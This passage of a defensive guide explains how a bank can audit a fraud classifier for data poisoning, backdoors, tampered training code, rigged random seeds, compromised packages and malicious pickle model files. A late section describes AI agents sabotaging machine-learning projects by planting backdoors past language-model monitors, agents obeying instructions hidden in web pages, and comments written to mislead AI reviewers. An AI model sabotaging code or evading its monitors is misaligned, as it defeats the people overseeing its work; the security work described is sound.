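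Tran and colleagues also prove that the method is certain to work when the squared distance between the clean and poisoned averages is at least 6σ²/ε. Here ε is the poisoned share of the rows with one label, and σ² is an upper limit on how much the representations vary in any direction. For a 5% share, the averages must be about 11σ apart. If 100 of the bank's nearly two million rows labelled "legitimate" are altered, the share is about 0.005% and the distance needed for the guarantee is about 350σ. If reviewers examine only the 18,100 rows that the processor labelled legitimate, that distance falls to 33σ. The method can succeed at smaller distances, but this difference is a strong reason to run it on each source separately.

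The method is also harder to apply if the fraud model consists of decision trees, because they have no layers to take a representation from. The reviewers would have to train a separate neural network on the same data. Tran and colleagues also tried the method on the raw images, but the signal was too weak.

Activation clustering starts in much the same way. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, train a network on the suspect data and record the outputs of its last hidden layer, called activations, for every training example. They separate the examples by label, compress each example's activations to a few numbers and use the standard k-means algorithm to divide each label's examples into two clusters. The idea is that the network may give a genuine speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a trigger the same label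 for different reasons, which the activations reflect.

K-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the reviewers need a way to interpret them. Chen and colleagues offer three:

- Relative size: in their experiments, clean data split into roughly equal clusters, while poison formed a small one.
- Fit: a measure called the silhouette score shows how distinct the clusters are, and a score above about 0.10 to 0.15 is suspicious.
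- Reclassification: a new model, trained without the suspect cluster, classifies the rows in it. If it mostly disagrees with their labels, the cluster is probably poisoned.

Clustering separated poisoned from clean examples over 99% of the time on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. Card transactions will probably be harder to separate. Legitimate payments may well divide into online and in-person purchases, and clustering would then pick up that division rather than a hidden group of 100 poisoned transactions. The size test could also raise a false alarm if the online and in-person groups differed greatly in size.

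Both methods have since done badly against more careful attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, each containing 100 poisoned ones. The method had the advantage of being given the category to search, and it could flag 135 images per set. It found none of the poisoned images in most sets, and almost half in the best case. Tajalli and colleagues report that their attack on tabular data evaded spectral signatures in over 78% of cases, even under the settings least favourable to the attacker.

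*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that a subtle trigger, such as a single changed pixel in CIFAR-10 images, may not separate poisoned from clean examples in a network's representations. Tran and colleagues had removed single-pixel backdoors from CIFAR-10, so successful detection evidently depends on more than the size of the trigger. A reviewer can still use either method to find rows worth inspecting, but if neither finds any, that is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

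### Retraining without one source

When reviewers suspect one source of training data, they can train a second model without it. Chen and colleagues warn that checks based on a model's performance, such as comparing the two models' accuracy on the test set, don't work against backdoors, because the reviewers have no test inputs that contain the trigger.

It is more useful to have the second model classify the rows it didn't train on. Because it was trained without the processor's batch, it could not have learned to associate the trigger with the label "legitimate", so it should classify many of the altered rows as fraud, provided they resemble fraud in other respects.

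Suppose it calls 480 of the processor's 18,100 "legitimate" rows fraud. These are 80 of the 100 altered rows and 400 unaltered ones. One in six of the disputed rows is altered, compared with one in 200 in the whole batch, and auditors can relabel all 480 in less time than a random sample of 1,000 would take. They can also look for values that the disputed rows share.

The reclassification test that Chen and colleagues use for clusters computes a score by dividing the number of rows the new model classifies as labelled by the number it assigns to the most common other class. A score below 1 is suspicious. For all 18,100 rows, the score is 17,620/480, or about 37, which does not look suspicious. For the 100 altered rows alone, it is 20/80, or 0.25. The score is therefore useful only after the reviewers have found a small group to test, such as one labeller's rows or rows that share an unusual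 combination of values.

A common automated label audit can miss altered rows. It splits the data randomly into parts, trains a model on all but one, and flags rows in the remaining part whose labels disagree with the model. With five parts and 100 altered rows, about 80 of those rows would be in the training data each time. The model could learn the backdoor from them and agree with the false labels on the other 20, which would then go unflagged. Excluding the altered rows' entire source from training avoids this, as long as no one has placed similar rows in another source.

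Some disagreements will occur only because the second model was trained on less information. If the processor handles all disputed overseas payments, a model trained without its labels may classify those payments poorly. The reviewers can estimate the ordinary effect of losing data by also training models without 20,000 random rows, but this won't reproduce the effect of losing a specialised source. Retraining also won't expose poisoned rows with correct labels, because the second model will tend to predict the same labels.

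### Training on separate partitions and voting

The checks so far try to find poison. Another approach is to train the model so that a small amount of poison provably can't change a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate partitions, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each record to a partition using only that record's contents, so adding or removing one record affects one partition, one model and at most one vote.

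Suppose the bank uses 51 partitions, and for a particular transaction 40 models vote "fraud" and 11 vote "legitimate". Each vote that changes sides reduces the lead of 29 by two. After 14 changes the result is 26 to 25, still fraud. After 15 it is 25 to 26, and the transaction goes through. In general, the number of changes a prediction is certain to survive is:

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

Here n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

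The number of altered records this guarantee covers depends on what the attacker can change. If the attacker can change only labels, and the rule that assigns records to partitions ignores labels, each altered record stays in its partition and affects one vote. The prediction is then guaranteed to stay the same with up to 14 altered records. If the attacker can change other values too, an altered record may move to another partition. Levine and Feizi count that as a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers only seven altered records.

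Neither figure covers the attack on the bank. If spread at random, 100 altered labels would reach about 44 of the 51 partitions. The backdoor might still fail, because two or three bad rows among the 39,000 in each partition may be too few to affect a model. But the guarantee counts a model's vote as lost if even one record in its partition has changed, regardless of how much poison the model can resist.

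More partitions would raise the limit. To cover 100 altered labels, the bank would need at least 201 partitions, and with 201 the guarantee would hold only for transactions on which every model agreed. Each model would learn from about 10,000 transactions, perhaps 50 of them fraudulent, and would probably be much worse at detecting fraud. Levine and Feizi's results show the same trade-off. For handwritten digits, which are easy to learn, they guaranteed at least half of the test predictions against more than 600 changed labels in the training set, with accuracy above 93%. For the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, they could guarantee half of the predictions against only nine added or removed images.

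*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting protects against backdoors as well as attacks without a trigger, provided the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record to train several models in a controlled way. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee if an unproven conjecture is true. The conjecture is roughly that the more examples a task takes to learn, the fewer poisoned ones any defence can tolerate.

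The bank could defend better against this particular attack by assigning records to partitions according to their source. If all 20,000 of the processor's records were in one partition, any number of false labels among them could change only one of the 51 votes. However, the correct labels would also influence only one vote, so the bank would lose most of the benefit of paying for them. It would also need to be sure that nobody at the processor could change the source field.

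## Examining training code, dependencies and the training environment

Even if every label in the bank's data is correct, the training code can change some of them after loading the file. The file's digest would still match, because the copy on disk stays the same. Reviewers therefore also need to read the code and check its dependencies and the machines that ran it.

### Code that changes what the model learns

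An ordinary software review checks whether code works, whether other developers can maintain it and whether an intruder could exploit it. Tampered training code can pass all three checks. It is also hard to spot because developers often have legitimate reasons to remove rows, give rare examples extra weight or handle some merchants differently. The reviewer has to ask why each of these steps exists and which rows it affects.

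| What the code does | Honest reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Changes labels | Correcting disputes that customers later withdrew | A condition that picks out a few rows, with no recorded reason |
| Drops or repeats samples | Removing duplicates, balancing fraud against legitimate payments | One kind of fraud disappears, or a few rows appear many times |
| Changes the loss | Making missed fraud cost more than a false alarm | Lower weights for rows with particular values |
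| Treats some customers or inputs differently | Separate handling of business cards | Card numbers, merchant names or dates written into the code |
| Controls random numbers | Making a training run repeatable | An unexplained seed, or a replacement for a standard random function |

The loss is the quantity that training minimises. In a fraud classifier, each transaction typically adds this much to it:

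ℓ = −w · [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment, p is the model's estimated probability of fraud, and w is a weight, normally 1. Suppose the model gives a real fraud a probability of 0.01. That transaction adds −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss, so training will adjust the model to raise p. If a line of code changes y to 0 for this row, the row adds only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, and training will push p even lower, which teaches the model to approve similar frauds. If the code sets w to 0 instead, the row adds nothing to the loss and has no effect on training.

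In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor by tampering only with the code that computes the loss. During training, the code created examples in memory that contained a trigger, and it balanced the backdoor against accuracy on the ordinary task. The attacker didn't need to watch the training, see the finished model or alter the stored data, so a reviewer who searched that data for poisoned examples would have found none.

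### Random numbers

Training code uses random numbers to divide data into training and test sets, to order the examples and to set a neural network's starting parameters. A generator computes these numbers from a random seed, so anyone who controls the generator or the seed can influence training without changing a row or label in the data.

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, bring together earlier attacks that work this way:

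- Choosing the order in which a network sees its examples can lower its accuracy or insert a backdoor.
- Controlling augmentation, the random cropping or recolouring of training images, can insert a backdoor while preserving overall accuracy.
- Controlling dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can make it worse at recognising chosen classes.
- Altering the starting parameters can reduce accuracy or make training take longer.

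These attacks target neural networks. If the fraud model consists of decision trees, a simpler abuse is more likely. Suppose the developers choose the test set at random and the model's true catch rate is 90%. If the test set contains 1,000 frauds, the measured rate typically varies by chance by about one percentage point. A developer who tries 100 random seeds and keeps the split with the best result can therefore expect to report about 92.4%, and the code will show only an ordinary seed value.

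Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 machine-learning frameworks and related libraries and found little agreement on how to choose seeds. Keras used the fixed text "global_seed" by default, and JAX left the choice to the user. PyTorch took its seed from the operating system's random source, except on 32-bit Windows, where it used the clock. As far as the researchers know, none of the 13 tested its generators with a full set of statistical tests. Most of the frameworks' own tests check basic properties, such as whether the same seed gives the same output, and a biased generator can pass that test.

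Clock-based seeds are dangerous when random noise is supposed to hide personal data. TensorFlow Federated, a library for training across many organisations, used the server's clock to seed the noise. If an attacker knows the server's start time to within ten seconds, and the clock counts in microseconds, there are only ten million possible seeds. The attacker can try them all by computer, then subtract the noise from what the server sent out.

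When a fraud classifier is trained without such privacy noise, a predictable seed in the bank's script is not evidence of tampering, because a fixed, recorded seed helps the reviewers repeat the training run. The reviewers need to know who chose the seed and whether they chose it before seeing any results.

Prabhu and colleagues propose a defence called RNGGuard, which first scans a framework's source code for every function that relies on random numbers. During training, it replaces the insecure functions in memory with its own versions. Its static mode makes sure that the seeds and generators meet set rules. Its dynamic mode also compares samples of 100 numbers with the distribution they should follow, and raises a warning if a deviation that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

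To test RNGGuard, researchers altered a PyTorch function that sets starting parameters so that it drew numbers from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. RNGGuard detected the change and restored the correct behaviour. One pass through the training data took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 seconds in static mode and 132 seconds in dynamic mode. For training with privacy noise, the times were 55 seconds without protection and 571 seconds in dynamic mode. A version that tested one sequence in ten while training ran reduced the dynamic mode's time to 108 seconds.

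That attack was easy to detect because it changed the shape of the distribution. A developer who picks a favourable seed gets numbers with exactly the right distribution, which would pass the statistical tests. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that insecure generators can pass such tests. The tests also raise false alarms, since a generator that has not been tampered with will fail about one test in 100 at that threshold. Because RNGGuard works only if the training script loads it first, anyone who can edit the script can remove it.

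The bank can deal with most of this with less work. The system that runs training, which developers don't control, can choose the seed at random and record it before the run starts. The reviewers can then train the model again with, say, ten other seeds. If the original model scores well above all ten, or gives different results from them on one type of transaction, the reviewers should find out why.

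### Comparing the reviewed code with the code that ran

Developers usually keep code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores each saved version as a "commit" and identifies it by a digest. The reviewers should start with the commit named in the training record and compare its files with those on the training machine, or in the container image if training ran in a container. A developer may have edited a file on the machine without committing the change, and reviewers who read only the commit would then be reviewing different code from what ran.

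Reviewers should identify code by its commit digest rather than by a tag, which is a readable name such as "v2.1". PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, recommends this in its *Incident Report* (2026) because people can move a tag to different code.

The reviewers then read the data-loading and feature code line by line, following the rows from the original files to the loss. It helps to run the code one step at a time and count the rows and fraud cases after each step. In the example below, the processor's labels arrived clean, but someone tampered with the feature code.

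| Step | Rows afterwards | Labelled fraud | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load transactions and labels | 2,012,400 | 10,060 | Not needed |
| Remove duplicates | 2,003,100 | 10,020 | Payment system sent some records twice |
| Remove rows with missing values | 2,000,000 | 10,000 | Old card terminals left fields blank |
| Compute features | 2,000,000 | 9,900 | None |

Computing features, such as the number of purchases in the past hour, should never change a label, so the last row shows reviewers which function to read first. The totals would stay the same if a function relabelled 100 frauds as legitimate and 100 legitimate payments as fraud. The row-by-row comparison of labels from the data examination would detect that. It would not detect a change inside the loss, because the finished table would still be correct, so reviewers also have to read the loss code and any code that sets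 weights.

### Static analysis and secrets

A static analysis tool examines code without running it and reports lines that match its rules. The rules mostly describe known security weaknesses, such as passing a user's input straight to a database. A line that gives some transactions a weight of zero is valid code and matches none of these rules, so the tool does not report it.

The same tools are more useful for deciding which code to read. Prabhu and colleagues used one of them, CodeQL, to trace every function that depends on a few basic random functions. A reviewer can write similar searches for code that changes the label column, sets a weight, fixes a seed, opens a network connection or loads a file. The list may be short enough for two people to read carefully, although the searches can miss code that builds its instructions while running.

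Reviewers also search for secrets, meaning passwords and access keys that developers have typed into code. Anyone who can read the code can use them, so if it contains a live key for the data store, everyone with access to the code could have tampered with the data. The search should cover old commits, because a key deleted from the latest version remains in the history. The bank should replace any key it finds and check the logs for its use.

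In 2023 NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the security of AI systems, measured how common such weaknesses are in research code. The team examined about 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that people had run on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between April 2020 and August 2023. It searched them for credentials with TruffleHog, which can check whether each one still works. It then converted the notebooks to ordinary Python files, because its static analysis tool, Semgrep, could not read notebooks directly. Finally, it scanned the code using 162 Semgrep rules.

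The search found over 140 different working credentials for services such as OpenAI, Amazon's cloud and GitHub. The most common risk was unsafe file loading. The team counted more than 45,000 places where code loaded files in pickle, a format that can run hidden code. This risk belongs with the checks on model files. The search also found misspelt package names, including "panda" for "pandas", and attackers publish malware under names like these. The search found no web addresses that Google's checking service associated with malware.

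These counts are a poor guide to how many projects were vulnerable. Many of the files were successive versions of the same work, and NVIDIA notes that only some of the findings were likely to be exploitable. Competition code may also be written less carefully than a bank's. But the team reports finding the same kinds of problem, including credentials, in more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning projects on GitHub. A reviewer should expect to find at least a few such problems in any team's research code.

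### Notebooks, configuration and scheduled jobs

The conversion step in NVIDIA's study is worth copying, because a scan that skips notebooks without warning will report no problems in them. Reviewers should also run each notebook from top to bottom in a fresh session, because developers can run cells in any order and then delete some, and the visible code may not produce the saved output.

Configuration files can alter a model as much as code can. One line might exclude a group of merchants, set the weight for fraud or point the script to a different label file. Some settings come from the command that starts the run or from the machine and don't appear in any configuration file, so the reviewers should compare the configuration file with the settings in the training log.

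Scheduled jobs also need review. At the bank, they include the nightly feature store update and perhaps a monthly retraining. The reviewers should list every job that can write to the training data or start a training run, then check which version of the code each job uses. A job that fetches the latest version each time could run unreviewed code.

### Pinned versions, lockfiles and mirrors

A dependency is outside software that the model's code needs to run. A training pipeline often has dozens, because packages depend on other packages. Their code normally runs with the same permissions as the training script, so a malicious package can read the data, change labels in memory or steal the account's keys.

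Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version to install. Without a pin, the installer may fetch whatever version is newest that day. A lockfile pins every package, including indirect dependencies, and records a digest for each downloaded file. PyPI warns that pip freeze, which many developers use for this purpose, records only names and versions. Its output is not a lockfile because it has no digests for the installer to check.

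Training machines must install packages only from a private mirror, which is the firm's own store of approved packages. In December 2022, a fake version of PyTorch's torchtriton component was on PyPI, while PyTorch kept the real one in its own package index for nightly test builds. Smith and Ingram explain that pip, the standard installer, gave PyPI priority when developers had listed PyTorch's index as an additional source. A bank could install a fake package in the same way if it adds a private mirror as an additional source but leaves PyPI enabled.

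### Package compromises in 2026

More recent attackers have taken over genuine packages, so spelling package names carefully does not protect against them. The best-documented case is LiteLLM, a library that connects software to AI models. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of it on PyPI after a compromise of Trivy, a vulnerability scanner, had exposed an access token. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, relayed reports that one version contained a file that ran a credential-stealing script every time Python started. A training script on the same machine could therefore trigger it without using LiteLLM.

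PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined LiteLLM 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. In that time, the malicious versions had over 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes, so about 46% of installs fetched a malicious version. PyPI puts the share at 40–50% and concludes that these users had not pinned a version.

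Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026) summarises the maintainers' account that the attacker used stolen developer credentials to point the official release pipeline at a lookalike copy of the code, which the pipeline then built, signed and published. The release was available for about two hours. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the release again used Python's startup process to steal credentials and could also load further code from outside.

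In the second compromise, the project's own pipeline had signed the malicious release, so checking the signature would not have exposed it. A lockfile from the week before would have kept it out, because it specified an older version with a different digest.

PyTorch Lightning, a library for training neural networks, is closer to the bank's own work. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that both versions appeared on 30 April 2026, 13 minutes apart. The malware was designed to steal credentials and use them to publish infected versions of other projects. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), tells users to assume the machine may be compromised, replace every credential on it and rebuild it from a clean state.

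These reports describe stolen credentials but no poisoned models. However, the malware ran where it could have altered training, and someone could use a stolen key months later. Reviewers should check each training machine's installation records for the affected versions. If any machine installed one, the bank should follow the maintainers' advice and retrain the model on the rebuilt machine.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that stops the installer from using packages published in the past few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, which were gone within three hours. It would also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with a scan for known vulnerabilities. Pinning has a similar drawback. *Secure code development for AI Systems*, a course chapter hosted by the EU, points out that a firm that never updates its pins misses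 security patches. Given what happened with Trivy, the bank should run the scanner under an account that can't publish packages, change training data or start training.

| Control | LiteLLM, March and October 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile made before the attack | Blocks both | A malicious version already in the lockfile |
| Three-day cooldown | Blocks both | Malware that stays undetected for longer |
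| Mirror of approved packages | Blocks both, unless it copies new releases automatically | Mistakes by whoever approves packages |
| Signature check | Would probably accept the October release | Theft of the publisher's credentials |

### Access to build systems and training machines

A build system automatically tests code, packages it or starts a training run. Someone who controls it can change the result without touching the code that reviewers read. Smith and Ingram describe setup errors in TensorFlow's build pipeline that would have let an attacker take over build machines and create malicious releases.

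At the bank, the reviewers should find out who can edit the pipeline's instructions, which events start the pipeline and which secrets it can read. PyPI advises projects to avoid triggers that outsiders can set off and to require a person's approval before publishing. An intruder who steals the approver's credentials can still give that approval. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the intruders used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). A physical security key that the approver must touch each time would be harder to abuse than a token saved on a laptop.

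Reviewers compare the list of people with access to the training machine against its login records for the days of training, using logs held on a separate system. They look for shared accounts, logins at odd hours and files changed during the run.

The EU-hosted chapter recommends monitoring outgoing network traffic during training, partly because some libraries download data or report usage without the user requesting it. The fraud model's training run needs to reach only the bank's data and package mirror. A firewall that blocks all other connections also makes it much harder for malware to send out stolen keys.

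The same chapter describes dividing the developers into two teams. One writes the code using synthetic data, and the other runs it on real data in a secure environment. This protects customers' privacy and stops the first team from editing real labels directly. The first team could still write code that changes labels later, so the second team must review the code before running it.

### Firmware and hardware

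Training code runs on top of the operating system, graphics drivers and firmware (software built into devices). In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published research on attacks at this level. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the firm's own announcement, reports that Eclypsium worked with NVIDIA to show that a compromise there could affect a model without ordinary security tools detecting it.

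Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and drivers. Attackers could also use memory controllers or the management processors that let administrators control a server remotely. Eclypsium, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), explains that a component with enough privileges can alter a model in memory after the usual checks have finished.

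Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, and its demonstration shows that they are possible, but not that criminals use them. The research concerns models in use, but by the same reasoning, someone with that much control over a training machine could change the data or parameters during training.

Attackers can also corrupt memory physically. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in a GPU's memory. Validators would notice this at once if it happened during training, but the bank would have to rely on monitoring if it happened in live use. Error-correcting memory is a common defence, but *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack that overcame it on a workstation GPU and gained full control of the host computer.

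This type of attack generally requires running code on the same hardware, so the risk is greatest on GPUs that the bank shares with other customers. If the fraud model consists of decision trees trained on the bank's own processors, GPU attacks hardly matter. For its most important models, the bank can rent machines that no other customer uses, record their firmware versions and compare them with the manufacturer's current list. Retraining on a second machine, ideally from another provider, also gives some protection, because an attacker would have to compromise both machines in the same way to avoid a visible difference between the two models.

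### Code written by AI agents

When an AI agent writes training code, the person named on the commit may not know why a particular filter or weight is there. Reviewers normally treat an unexplained line as suspicious, but in agent-written code many harmless lines will have no explanation. The bank can make missing explanations more useful as a warning sign by requiring a developer to give a written reason for every change to labels, samples, the loss or seeds. It should also store the agent's instructions and activity log with the commit.

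Agents also create new routes into the pipeline. An agent may follow instructions hidden in a web page or file that it reads, which would let an outsider influence the code without an account on the bank's systems. Agents sometimes request packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register those names. A private mirror blocks these packages if the agent can't add to it. Attackers also target the software that runs agents. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers published two malicious versions of the package in about half an hour in November 2026. Agents should therefore work under their own accounts, with no access to real labels or to the system that approves code.

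AI tools can also review code, and a bank whose agents produce more code than its staff can read will probably need them. The most relevant evidence comes from *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT* (Ward, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025), which had AI agents sabotage machine-learning projects, for example by planting backdoors, while other language models monitored the work. The monitors were good at detecting sabotaged code, and combining several monitors' judgements helped, but the paper concluded that monitoring might not be reliable enough where the stakes are high. Models have since improved considerably at both writing subtle code and reading it, so these results are a poor guide to how a current tool would perform on a bank's own code.

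The bank can measure for itself how reliably the tool detects harmful changes. In an isolated copy of the code, the reviewers insert 20 changes of the kinds they fear, such as a weight that depends on one merchant, and count how many the tool finds. If it finds all 20, they can be fairly confident that it detects more than about 86% of similar changes, because a tool with a lower rate would find all 20 less than 5% of the time. They should repeat the test with misleading comments in the code, since an attacker can write comments to persuade an AI reviewer that a line is harmless.

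False alarms determine how useful the tool is. Suppose the bank makes 5,000 code changes a year and one is malicious. A tool that detects 90% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms a year. Staff could investigate that many, but if the bank let the tool approve everything else, it would still have a one-in-ten chance of accepting the malicious change. People should therefore read every change to labels, samples, the loss or seeds, including those the tool doesn't flag.

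## Checking model files and components from outside suppliers

A model file can contain its own code, which reviewers may miss even if they read every line of the bank's training code. In some formats, this code runs as soon as someone opens the file, and it can do as much damage as a malicious package.

### How loading a file can run a program

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, distinguish code-based formats, which store instructions for rebuilding a model, from data-based formats, which only describe it. Python's pickle format is code-based. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, explain that Python carries out a pickle file's instructions one at a time. To rebuild one layer of a neural network, the instructions might be:

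1. Import the Python class that defines this kind of layer.
2. Read the layer's size and parameters from the file.
3. Call the class with those values, which creates the layer.
4. Attach the layer to the model.
5. Stop and return the finished model.

A pickle file specifies which functions Python imports and calls when loading it, and ordinary loading doesn't check that they have anything to do with a model. An attacker can choose a function that deletes files or contacts a server, and Python will run that function. Pickle allows arbitrary functions because models can contain almost any kind of object.

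The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of them, which lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file. The loader copies the numbers from those positions, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, adds that the loader rejects a file unless the listed arrays fill it exactly. For example, an array of 1,000 × 256 four-byte numbers takes up 1,024,000 bytes, so a file that lists only this array must contain exactly that much data.

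A safetensors file doesn't contain the model's structure. The loading program has to get that from another source, which may be a Python script in the same download.

| Format | What it may contain | Does loading run code? | What remains to be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Parameters, structure, and calls to any Python function | Yes, by design | Everything the file imports and calls |
| Safetensors | Parameters and a description of them | No | Scripts, tokenizer and configuration in separate files |
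| ONNX | Parameters and a graph of predefined operations | Not by design | The graph, which can have hidden behaviour built into it |
| Keras (.keras) | Parameters, a description of the structure, sometimes Python code | Safe mode is meant to block it | Embedded code, custom parts, the safe-mode setting and the Keras version |
| GGUF, used for language models | Parameters, settings and a chat template | Not by design | The template, and any data after the last parameter |

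PyTorch, which uses pickle, has a restricted loading mode that accepts only arrays and simple values. Restricted loaders can also reject harmless models. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which one such loader, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

The protection that safer formats and settings provide depends on the software that reads them. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code despite such protections, including the first officially recorded flaws in Keras's safe mode. The bank should therefore keep its loading software up to date and record which version the reviewers used.

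The bank's own classifier needs a safe format too. If it is an XGBoost model, the bank's developers can save it as JSON, which contains no executable code. XGBoost's developers recommend pickle for saving the training settings along with the model, but the bank can keep those settings in a separate text file.

### How common malicious files are

Most published counts come from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. For *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug and ran it for over three months on a mirror of the hub kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. For *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), Ali and Case ran models uploaded in March to May 2026 and monitored their behavior. Düzgün searched every public model on Hugging Face for tampered GGUF files. In *4M Models Scanned*, the security firm Protect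 AI reported what its scanner had flagged by April 2025.

| Source | Searched | Found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,000 models | 91 malicious | 1 in 7,700 |
| Ali and Case | 145,000 models on three hubs | 41 malicious, all on Hugging Face | 1 in 3,500 |
| Düzgün | 3,273,389 repositories | 5 malicious GGUF models | 1 in 650,000 |
| Protect AI | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious features | 1 in 27 |

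The rates differ mainly because the searches counted different things. Protect AI flags any file that could run unexpected code, whatever its purpose, while Düzgün looked for two kinds of tampering in one format. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 as real-world malware. One of those gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine and was downloaded 108 times in the three days before they detected it. MalHug also found nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets, so a downloaded dataset needs the same checks as a model.

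Developers often use models that a scanner has flagged. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found that 22.1% of 16,977 models from Protect AI's database were named in public code on GitHub. Some of those were test models that never reach a live system. But none of the recurring patterns the researchers found in how developers loaded flagged models included a check on where the model came from.

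### The intake procedure

Reviewers should start at the publisher's own website and follow its link to the hub, because popularity on the hub is easy to fake. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release with a password-stealing program added. The copy reached the top of the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that had "liked" the copy had names that looked auto-generated.

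The reviewers then record the exact version by its commit digest, because a publisher can change the files later. In the main campaign that Düzgün found, the attacker uploaded two models and altered their templates days afterwards. The bank should also keep its own copy and load the model only from there. The hub itself can be a target. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026.

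Next, the reviewers scan the files without loading them. A scanner for pickle files reads each file's instructions and reports what they would import or call. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file each time someone changes a repository, but a file may have no result because its scan is pending or has failed. Among 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, Qin and colleagues found that 9.3% used pickle and that 685 of the 9,544 pickle-based files had no scan result.

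Scanners vary widely in what they detect. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, ModelScan detected 29%, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The true rates are probably lower for all four, since the 41 exclude any malicious model that Ali and Case's own tool missed. Researchers have got malicious files past all the common scanners, so a clean scan does not prove that a file is safe.

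False alarms are the other difficulty. In Qin and colleagues' study, PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25.1%. If 40 of 100,000 files were malicious and a scanner with that false-alarm rate detected them all, it would also flag about 25,000 harmless files, and only one flag in 626 would be correct. Qin and colleagues' own scanner wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless files on a benchmark they built. At that rate, about one flag in 19 would be correct. Hugging Face had no scan result for most of the 706 files, so PickleScan may do better on ordinary files. Even so, reviewers should look up the function that caused a flag before rejecting the model.

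If the publisher offers a safetensors copy, the bank should use it. Otherwise, the reviewers should convert the file themselves. Conversion requires loading the original, so they should do it on an isolated machine and load the file in restricted mode if that works. Online conversion services are also risky. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that HiddenLayer built a malicious model that let it impersonate Hugging Face's conversion service and propose changes to other people's models. The reviewers then run the same inputs through both versions and check that the outputs match. Conversion removes the pickle instructions but keeps every parameter, including any that produce a backdoor.

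The isolated machine should have no network connection, customer data or passwords. The reviewers load the model there and run it on typical inputs, because some malicious code starts only when the model makes a prediction. They look for new programs starting, attempts to connect to a server, and access to unrelated files. The bank should wipe the machine afterwards.

One loading command can generate thousands of requests to the operating system, nearly all of them from ordinary machine-learning software, so this activity is hard to interpret. Ali and Case report that an earlier method flagged suspicious requests for people to review, but 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms. Their tool, ModelShield, links each request to the model operation that caused it. It raised no false alarms on an independent dataset and took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, but it can't detect code that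 does nothing harmful during monitoring. Without such a tool, reviewers can load a trusted model of the same type on the same machine and compare the two logs.

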